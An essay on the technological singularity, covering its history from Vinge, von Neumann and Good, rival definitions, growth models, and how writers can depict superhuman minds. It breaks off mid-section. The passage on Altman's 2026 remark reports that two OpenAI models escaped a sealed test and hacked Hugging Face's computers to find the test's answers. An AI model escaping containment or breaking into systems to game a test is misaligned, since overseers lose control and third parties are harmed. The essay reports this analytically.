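# The Technological Singularity and the Writing of Minds Beyond Our Own

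## Where the idea came from and the problem it set for writers

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history after which events can no longer be foreseen or understood by people living before it. Most accounts attribute it to technology, usually the creation of minds better than human ones. The word comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving physically useful results. In physicists' models of a black hole, there is a singularity at the centre, where the whole mass is compressed into a vanishingly small volume.

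Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) did more than anyone to apply the word "singularity" to technology. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote hard science fiction, which tries to keep to what science allows. From 1983 onwards he argued in print that the singularity was close. He had run into the idea long before that, when an editor rejected one of his stories.

### The story Vinge could not sell

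In March 1966 the American magazine *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", the first story Vinge sold in the United States. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whom surgeons have made about as clever as a person. The experimenters have also linked his brain wirelessly to a large database, and by accident the link gives him access to the United States government's main database. Norman asks for everything in it and soon learns that asking was a federal crime. He uses his knowledge of the building to escape, works out from scattered facts who the local Soviet spies are, and goes to them for help in reaching Canada. The Americans capture him near the limit of the link's range, search the spies' memories, and discover that the Soviet Union has done the same thing to a dog.

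The obvious sequel would have been about a human being. In *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), a collection of his short fiction, Vinge called it the "important" story and admitted that he never wrote it. He did once try something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, who rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

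Campbell's refusal carried more weight than anyone else's in the field. He had a physics degree and had made his name writing space epics, then darker stories such as "Who Goes There?" (1938), the source of the film *The Thing*. He edited the magazine from 1937, when it was called *Astounding*, until his death in 1971. By 1939 he had discovered Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. He also supplied his authors with ideas, and Asimov always gave him at least half the credit for the Three Laws of Robotics. But SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr* also records a decline after about 1950, when his editing restricted writers more than it stimulated them, few major authors began their careers with him, and he grew less and less tolerant of disagreement. He wrote to Vinge in this later period, and "neither can anyone else" sounds typical of it.

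Campbell's claim was wrong if taken literally. Daniel Keyes had published "Flowers for Algernon" in 1959, a story narrated by a man of low intelligence whom surgeons turn into a genius. Readers can follow him because his genius stays within the range that some people reach. They can follow Norman the chimpanzee for the same reason, since he starts below his author's level and rises to about that level. But if a character who is already at the author's level received the same surgery and database, the author would have to describe thinking that he cannot do. This narrower claim has lasted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, later gave the name Vinge's Law to the idea that a character cannot be much smarter than the author.

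Vinge concluded that the problem went beyond craft. He had extended a technology step by step, as hard science fiction writers normally do, and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He suggested that Mark Twain might have predicted television, but that no dog could have, however bright. People would be to an amplified mind roughly what the dog is to Twain. The best a writer could do was creep up to the edge of the abyss, which in practice meant, among other tricks, keeping superhuman characters offstage.

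Vinge told this story in 1987, four years after he began writing about the singularity as a forecast, and by then he may have seen more in the rejection than he did when it arrived. Some evidence does support the earlier date. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the ending of "Bookworm, Run!" already touched on how radically things might change, though he didn't yet have the word for it.

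### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

Others had reached similar ideas in other ways. John von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and helped to found modern computing. After he died in February 1957, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend for 25 years, wrote a memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. These seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on in the form we know.

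That sentence is the only record of the remark. Ulam paraphrases von Neumann, gives no date, and does not mention thinking machines. The causes he lists are technical progress and changing ways of life in general, which give little reason to read artificial minds into the remark, even though von Neumann spent his last years on the theory of automata and the nervous system. The preceding sentence is about a different worry, that humanity might one day lose interest in science.

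"Essential singularity" is also a technical term. In the theory of functions, it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so the function cannot be extended smoothly to the point itself. Ulam does not make clear whether von Neumann meant the phrase so exactly. But a page later he compares von Neumann's political forecasting to "analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which fails at an essential singularity. Ulam adds that von Neumann's forecasts of events before and during the Second World War mostly came true, but the new catastrophe he thought very likely soon after the war did not happen.

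I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, supplied a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

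Each step is short, but the argument leaves out how much better each new machine would be and how long it would take to build, so the runaway could last an afternoon or a century. Good had already written in a 1959 report of an "explosion" that might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note from his paper reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000, but nobody did.

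In his own summary of the paper, Good said he was ready to guess at the design of the first ultraintelligent machine, but its successors would be designed by machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Novelists will recognise this problem. Vinge faced it too, though Good came to it through engineering. Good also found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction, and added that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

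### Vinge's word and his forecast

Vinge did not get the idea from Good. He told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's 1960s paper, in an answer that began with his own stories. He first used the word singularity in his sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled that the thought struck him there that once anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative impulse would soon no longer come from us, and so the results would be "in some sense unknowable".

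Vinge then wrote an opinion column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has found no earlier printed use. In about 900 words, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Much of the column is about writing science fiction. He wrote that the singularity already troubled a number of science fiction writers because it ruled out any realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future. In his view, anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

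Vinge gave the fullest statement of the idea ten years later, in a talk at a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

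Only the last of these, biology, does not depend on better computer hardware. Vinge grouped the network and interface routes together as intelligence amplification, the subject of "Bookworm, Run!". He thought amplification would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but found he could not claim that. People evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and a being made from scratch might turn out kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

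Vinge first wrote that he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such predictions for thirty years, Vinge then gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is seven years beyond his original thirty, and as of October 2026 it is about four years away.

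The dates rest on the steady improvement of hardware and a guess about how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers of the day could be as much as ten billion times too weak. Vinge allowed that if this minority was right, the singularity might never come, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He also thought that good software would take many false starts after the hardware was ready, and that the final step might surprise even the people who took it. He imagined a researcher protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic".

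Vinge distinguished his idea from those of his forerunners. He thought von Neumann had normal progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity"; without it, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. In his view, Good had described the runaway correctly but stopped short of its worst consequence. A machine of the kind Good defined would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees, so Good's proviso about docility mattered far more than Good had suggested.

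In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that hard science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete effect of the approaching Singularity, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead. Then galactic empires came to look like something only posthuman beings would run, and by 1993 so did empires within the solar system. Vinge expected other arts to face the same problem. He had already met comic-book writers who worried about how to draw anything spectacular once ordinary technology could do everything a reader can see.

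### Intelligence, superintelligence and language models

The most useful definition of intelligence for a story may be the one in Vinge's essay, which describes it as the ability to work out in advance what will happen, over a wide range of problems, and to choose actions accordingly. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out on living animals, and the ones that fail die. A human can test an idea in a rough mental model of the world and discard a bad one without dying, thousands of times faster than selection could.

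A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, was not a superintelligence because it could do nothing else. Vinge told Blaschke that such a mind would be "smarter than humans in every way we think of humans being smart and creative", which includes writing novels. A mind might get there by running a human kind of thought much faster, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, or by thinking in some better way. Both seem physically possible. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that no natural law makes the present range of human ability the best possible.

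The artificial intelligence that most readers now know is the language model, and it shapes what they expect of any machine in a story. Developers make one by having a program with billions of adjustable numbers go through an enormous body of text, most of it by human authors, and predict each fragment from those before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. The program can then produce new text by repeatedly predicting a fragment and adding it to the end. Developers train it further, with examples and graded attempts, until it works as an assistant that answers questions or as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

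Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and thought people would probably build it in their own image. The phrase is a fair description of a language model, whatever one thinks of its intelligence, and language models do talk like people because they learned from what people wrote. But how human a mind is and how capable it is are separate matters. Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence include improving the brain of a person, who starts out human, and a computer waking up, which need not share anything with us except the problems it can solve.

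### The order of a writer's decisions

Anyone who wants to write about the singularity, or to judge what others have written, has to make a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The first is what causes the change, because von Neumann's general acceleration, Good's runaway machine design and Vinge's superhuman minds lead to different stories, and later authors have added their own definitions. The second is whether change could outrun human understanding, and how fast, since a slow change leaves room for characters who keep up.

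A person can know only some things about a mind better than their own. A chess player who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue, yet anyone could have predicted that it would usually win. Authors face the same limit, which affects how near to the event they should set a story and how they can keep its world understandable. Once they have settled that, they can decide whether to show a superior mind from outside, through what it does to other people, or from inside, by writing its thoughts and plans, which is the attempt that Campbell turned down. They must also decide how much the mind resembles a person, which is harder now that readers have a talking machine to compare it with. Some writers also date their stories and offer them as forecasts, as Vinge did with 2005 and 2030, and those need to be judged as forecasts as well as stories.

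## Deciding which singularity is meant

In late July 2026, three news organisations explained the word "singularity" differently. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had just said on a podcast that we are "now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, took the word to mean artificial intelligence (AI) surpassing humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took it to mean AI that can improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) described a point at which AI-driven progress accelerates beyond people's ability to predict or control it.

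Any of these events could happen without the others. A program might improve itself for years and still be less intelligent than its users. A machine might outthink everyone without ever redesigning itself. Governments lost control of events in the summer of 1914 without any thinking machine. A writer who doesn't define "singularity" will not know what to show on the day it comes, or whether there is such a day.

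### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools of thought in a September 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI research organisation he founded. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

Supporters of *accelerating change* argue that people wrongly expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the past ones did. New technology speeds up the development of more technology, so change comes faster today than it did 500 years ago, and it came faster then than 5,000 years ago. The strong version holds that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when an invention will arrive. An observer could test the core claim by measuring how long successive technologies take to spread, and the strong claim by comparing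 dated predictions with what happened. Neither version implies a particular date for the singularity, because an exponential curve rises by the same percentage every year, and the point where it seems to turn upwards depends on the scale of the axes.

The *event horizon* school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will be stranger than most science fiction, with changes that go beyond better gadgets. Its strong claim is that predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent, so the future after such a mind appears is absolutely unpredictable.

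The event horizon thesis would gain support if a superintelligence existed and well-informed forecasts began to fail in their broad outlines as well as their details. Failed forecasts alone would prove little, since experts have missed plenty of ordinary events. Nobody living beforehand could confirm the strong claim, but people living afterwards could refute it by finding a few earlier forecasts that had got the new world right.

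The *intelligence explosion* is Good's runaway process of self-improvement, and Yudkowsky listed himself among its advocates. Yudkowsky's core claim is that Good's loop applies to any technology that raises intelligence, not only to machines. For example, someone with a computer linked to their brain would probably use the extra ability to design a better link. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of about the same size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors, which are far faster than neurons, and would reach superintelligence before hitting any physical limit.

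This is the easiest of the three to look for. An observer would measure how fast AI is improving, estimate how much of that speed comes from AI itself, and then check whether that speedup led to another. For the process to sustain itself, each improvement must lead, on average, to further improvement larger than itself. If the average is only 0.9 times as large, the improvements die out after adding up to about ten times the first.

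Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another but the strong claims do not. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecaster is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the strong event horizon claim is true, and assuming the old pace of progress, which is far too slow if the strong explosion claim is true. The strong event horizon and explosion claims also conflict, though Yudkowsky did not work this out. If the first superhuman minds will improve rapidly until they reach physical limits, then we can predict something definite about the world after they arrive.

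Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the three schools of thought together into "Singularity paste". He also rejected some rival definitions. An old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky objected that nothing follows from this definition, since a school of thought also needs premises and a conclusion.

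### Kurzweil's dates and the S-curve

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

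The 2029 prediction is easy to test, because one thing that some person can do and no AI can would refute it. The billionfold figure is harder to interpret. In 2005 Kurzweil reached it by counting calculations. He put one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and so ten billion people at 10²⁶. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times a thousand dollars, that year's machines would have a billion times the capacity of all living people. An economist could check whether that much hardware existed, but would still not know whether it could think well or had merged with people.

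Kurzweil gets his date for the singularity by assuming that the trends continue smoothly, and then says that life beyond that date is hard for us to imagine. This is close to the combination Yudkowsky warned against. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, but Kurzweil's curves contain no such break. His record as a forecaster is also disputed. In 2010 he scored his own past predictions at 86 per cent correct, but some independent estimates are much lower.

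Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, disputed the exponential curves themselves in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" (2012), arguing that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. Growth in a limited environment follows an S-curve, which climbs slowly, then steeply, and then levels off near a ceiling. Bacteria in a dish and sales of a new product both follow this pattern. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so someone who sees only that part will wrongly expect growth to keep accelerating.

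Kurzweil had addressed this objection in 2005. He wrote that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limit, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the successive curves add up to an exponential. That has been true of computing for about a century, though a succession of S-curves can also level off. Modis's argument is strong against any forecast that extends a trend to infinity, but weaker against Vinge, whose singularity requires only a mind greater than ours. If the limit on intelligence is far above the human level, technology could level off as Modis expects and still leave people far behind.

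### Chalmers's argument, step by step

In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues for a singularity mostly without growth curves. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the smartest human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the smartest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long.

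Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a war that destroys the laboratories, a general loss of interest, or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still not expect a machine of human-level intelligence in their lifetime.

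Chalmers defended the premise that there will be AI by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to imitate it closely on a computer, and that the imitation would be intelligent. Evolution also supports the premise, because it produced human intelligence without understanding anything.

The premise that AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get a more intelligent result. Having children produces human-level minds, but parents can't adjust the method to get a genius. Training a computer program is usually extendible, because the developers can give it more computing power or more examples.

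The last premise is Good's runaway, which works only if the steps do not shrink too quickly. If the first machine were 10 per cent better than its designers, the next 5 per cent better than that, and the next 2.5, with each gain half the last, the machines would keep improving for ever but level off about 21 per cent above the original designers. Chalmers therefore needed what he called the proportionality thesis, that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems.

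David Thorstad, another philosopher, challenged this point in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). He thought that advocates had given too little evidence for their claim that growth would be extraordinarily fast for a long time. Good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One slow stage in a process, such as building a factory, can hold back the whole however fast the other stages become. Physical resources run short. In fields such as chess, exponentially more computing power has produced only steady gains in performance.

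Thorstad's objections do not refute the first two premises. He could accept that machines will match and even surpass people while denying that the first to do so would start a runaway process. To answer him, someone would have to show that AI had kept accelerating AI research for years while the numbers of researchers and chips grew no faster than before.

### The social singularity

The definitions so far all concern changes to machines or minds, but the philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a change to society. He uses "social singularity" to mean a social discontinuity that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity, which may come later or never.

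Jedlička starts from two recent scenarios, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which humanity gradually loses its influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. He grants that they cover far more of society than older stories of sudden takeover, but objects that nobody in them resists. Every feedback loop in these scenarios makes the danger worse, though people in the past have noticed what was happening to them, argued about it and changed course.

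His model is a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were sound. Expectations about AI could work the same way, as people form movements and countermovements, governments go separate ways, or users grow attached to the machines or turn against them out of resentment. Jedlička also borrows from the historian Alex Roland the idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore make a choice both when they invent a thing and when they use it.

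To show that a social singularity had happened, an observer would need evidence of an abrupt break in how people live or govern themselves, and good reason to think that anticipation caused it. The cause gets harder to establish as the machines improve, because a worker who strikes over AI may be reacting to a forecast or to layoffs that have already happened. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, an essay that is partly a joke, offers one way to separate the two. It fits curves that reach infinity on a definite date to several measures of AI, and finds that only human attention to the subject actually follows such a curve. For the other measures, the infinite date marks only the point where the trend had to break. The essay includes the caveat that one measure had only two data points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers will always fit exactly.

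### Testing Altman's claim

Altman spoke on the *Relentless* podcast of 25 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Elon Musk also posted that we are in the singularity. Altman did not define "singularity". In The Indian Express' fuller account, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he said that AI had been moving along an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

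Read as a claim about **accelerating change**, the remark is true but almost uninformative. If no point on the curve is special, Altman could have said the same in 2016 or could say it in 2036. Quiroz-Gutierrez noticed that on this gradual view, people can treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. No evidence could then show that it hasn't.

The **event horizon** fits much worse. In June 2025 Altman wrote in a blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that we were already "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Fortune (2025) explained "takeoff" as the moment AI begins to improve itself, and judged from the title that Altman expected a slow one. In the same post he forecast systems that could work out novel insights in 2026, and perhaps robots able to do real tasks in 2027. Someone past an event horizon in Vinge's strong sense could not make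 such forecasts. This year's mathematical results also bear out the 2026 forecast fairly well, which suggests that well-informed people can still predict some way ahead.

The kind of mind Vinge described does not exist yet. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, compared Altman's remark with Vinge's essay and found neither superhuman intelligence nor machines that redesign themselves without people. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they also doubt that comparing human and machine intelligence makes sense, because the two do not lie on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This unevenness is a good reason to distrust any account in which machine intelligence passes ours at a single moment. It is a weaker objection to Vinge, since machines could eventually learn the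 tasks they now fail at.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a different objection. He said escaping the test would be part of a singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself going, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them. OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's criterion is loss of human control, which none of Yudkowsky's three schools includes in its definition, and an intelligence explosion could happen with the AI following human orders throughout.

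The best evidence concerns the **intelligence explosion**, and most of it appeared after Altman spoke. It is about Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one.

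METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On the simplest reading, AI alone would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The explosion school's core claim is that a technology made by intelligence speeds up the making of more intelligence, and this is the first time that has been observed in any detail from outside a laboratory.

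The number is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster, and the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would otherwise be, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

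Outsiders also cannot check the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

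Anthropic's own figures had been rising towards METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the company's August risk report, which put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", with a private version that called a factor of 2 or more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the company's September document on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5. Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. One writer whom thezvi quotes extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Half a year of ratings is little data to extrapolate from, and Modis would point out that the early part of an S-curve looks the same.

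None of this yet establishes the strong claim. A team that becomes permanently twice as fast has had a large, one-time improvement. In an explosion, that doubling would lead to another, and METR's comparison of two periods cannot show whether this will happen. METR saw no serious bottleneck for the next twelve months, which goes against Thorstad, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it was not confident in the result. People still do the research, mostly with AI as an assistant, and McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so its schedule also implies that AI does not yet do this research without people. A second measurement in late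 2027, using the same index, would be much more informative than the first.

By Kurzweil's definition, Altman is nineteen years early, and people have not merged with machines. People could argue over whether AI in Chalmers's sense exists, given how uneven today's systems are, but AI++ plainly does not.

The claim may come closest to making itself true in the sense of the **social singularity**, because Altman is one of a small number of people whose statements about AI move money and policy. Others have joined him, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October that "the singularity is here". *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) quotes Vinge on a point where our models must be discarded, but defines the event more mildly, as AI speeding up science until people find it hard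 to keep up. Clark still treats the runaway as a forecast. In May, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor without human help at 60 per cent or more by the end of 2028.

People are acting on such statements, though not yet in a way that amounts to a break. The AI Futures Project, which publishes dated forecasts, moved its timeline five months earlier after METR's report. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, investors pushed them 17 per cent above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) called this both perverse and sensible, since if the warnings are right the loss will not matter. But investors were buying shares in fast-growing companies before anyone expected a singularity. Both men also had companies heading for the stock market when they spoke, which is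 a reason to want more evidence than their word.

So Altman's remark is empty in one sense of the word, premature in most of the others, and partly supported in the sense of Good's core claim. The computer scientist Grady Booch has complained that the word is too imprecise, and too loaded with hopes and fears, for rational discussion. Even careful users confuse its senses. A commenter on an essay by Kelly, the technology writer, objected that a singularity was always about a change of state, like crossing the horizon of a black hole, and not about rates of growth. Kelly apparently replied, conceding that he had confused this with an intelligence explosion and adding that a change of state could come any day, long before the explosion.

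### What each choice gives a writer

Accelerating change suits a long story with many generations in it. The author can date events, introduce inventions at a plausible rate and let most characters cope, as people coped with railways. Such a story lacks a natural climax, because nothing in particular happens. Following Modis, an author could instead make the levelling-off of change the subject, in a society that has built all its hopes on continued acceleration.

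A story built on the strong event horizon claim inspires the most awe but cannot show what caused it. An author who adopts the claim and then describes the far side in detail contradicts the premise, so the story has to stop at the horizon or go around it. The core claim is much easier to write with because it allows a strange world and some correct guesses about it, as long as the strangeness goes deeper than the technology.

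An intelligence explosion gives the writer a cause, time pressure and a reason for secrecy. Anthropic's redactions are already a plot of this kind, in which a company hides what makes it faster so that rivals can't copy it. The writer also needs to explain why each improvement leads to a bigger one, and why the need for factories, experiments and scarce chips didn't slow the process down. The human characters may have very little time to act.

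Kurzweil's version keeps people at the centre, since they become the superior minds. A reader can follow one person through the change, at least for a while, and the author doesn't have to explain an alien intelligence. But a story that uses his dates will look old if 2029 passes without the human-level AI he predicts, and once people merge with machines, the author has to describe a mind a billion times larger than their own from the inside.

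Chalmers is useful to a plotter because each of his conditions can fail, and failure through war, boredom or prohibition would each make a different novel. His "soon after" can mean decades, which leaves room for a whole political life between the machine that equals us and the machine that far surpasses us, but his account doesn't supply urgency.

A story about the social singularity needs no superior mind, so Campbell's objection does not apply. Every character can be an ordinary person reacting to rumours, forecasts and share prices, and the definition already includes conflict. The newsletter Telling the Future expresses uncertainty about whether a singularity is approaching, and more concern about the forces that could tear society apart before one arrives, which give a novelist plenty of material. But a reader who came for the superior mind will feel cheated if it never appears, and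 if it does appear, the author has to choose one of the other definitions.

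## Working out whether change can outrun understanding

Several meanings of "singularity" involve people losing track of events because too much happens too quickly. They rest on the argument from speed, which starts from two claims. The amount of change in a year keeps rising, while a person's rate of learning hardly rises, since human brains are much the same in every generation. If both claims stay true for long enough, each year will eventually bring more new things than anyone can learn in a year, and people will fall further behind every year. The argument doesn't require a superhuman mind, so it could hold in a world of ordinary people with very good tools.

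People can fall behind on most new knowledge without losing control. For centuries, nobody has been able to keep up with everything. A doctor in 1900 could not read every medical journal, and few airline passengers have ever been able to explain a jet engine, yet hospitals and airlines kept working. People lose control only when they fall behind on what they need to know to foresee events and correct mistakes, which is a much smaller body of knowledge. An author therefore has to decide what the characters must understand, and then whether that knowledge is growing too fast for them.

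### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, a quantity x rises by a fixed percentage each year, though writers often use the term for any fast growth. The equation is dx/dt = kx, where k is the yearly rate, and its solution is x = x₀·e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount and t is the time in years. At 5 per cent a year, the quantity doubles about every 14 years. It grows without limit but is finite at every date.

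In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. The equation is dx/dt = kx^(1+a), with a greater than zero, so the percentage rate is kx^a. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − a·k·x₀^a·t)^(1/a). The bracket falls to zero at t = 1/(a·k·x₀^a), when the formula gives infinity.

Suppose both quantities start at 1 and grow at first by 5 per cent a year, with a = 1 for the hyperbolic one.

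| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity takes ten years to double. By then its growth rate has doubled too, so the next doubling takes five years, and the one after that two and a half. All the doublings fit within 20 years, however many there are. For most of that time the two curves look much alike, and an observer in year 10 with rough data could easily mistake one for the other.

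The date when the quantity becomes infinite depends heavily on a, which nobody can observe directly. If a is 0.1, it comes after 200 years. If a is below zero, as in Thorstad's case where ideas get harder to find, growth is slower than exponential. With a = −0.5, the quantity reaches only 2.25 by year 20.

The argument from speed still works without an infinity. If a person can learn 0.1 units a year, new material arrives faster than that after about 6 years on the hyperbolic curve and about 14 on the exponential one. People fall behind in both cases, and the hyperbolic curve merely adds a date on which the formula breaks down.

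### A date that has passed

Forecasters have been calculating such dates for more than a century. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace his reasoning to the doubling rate of coal output, which he extended to human thought.

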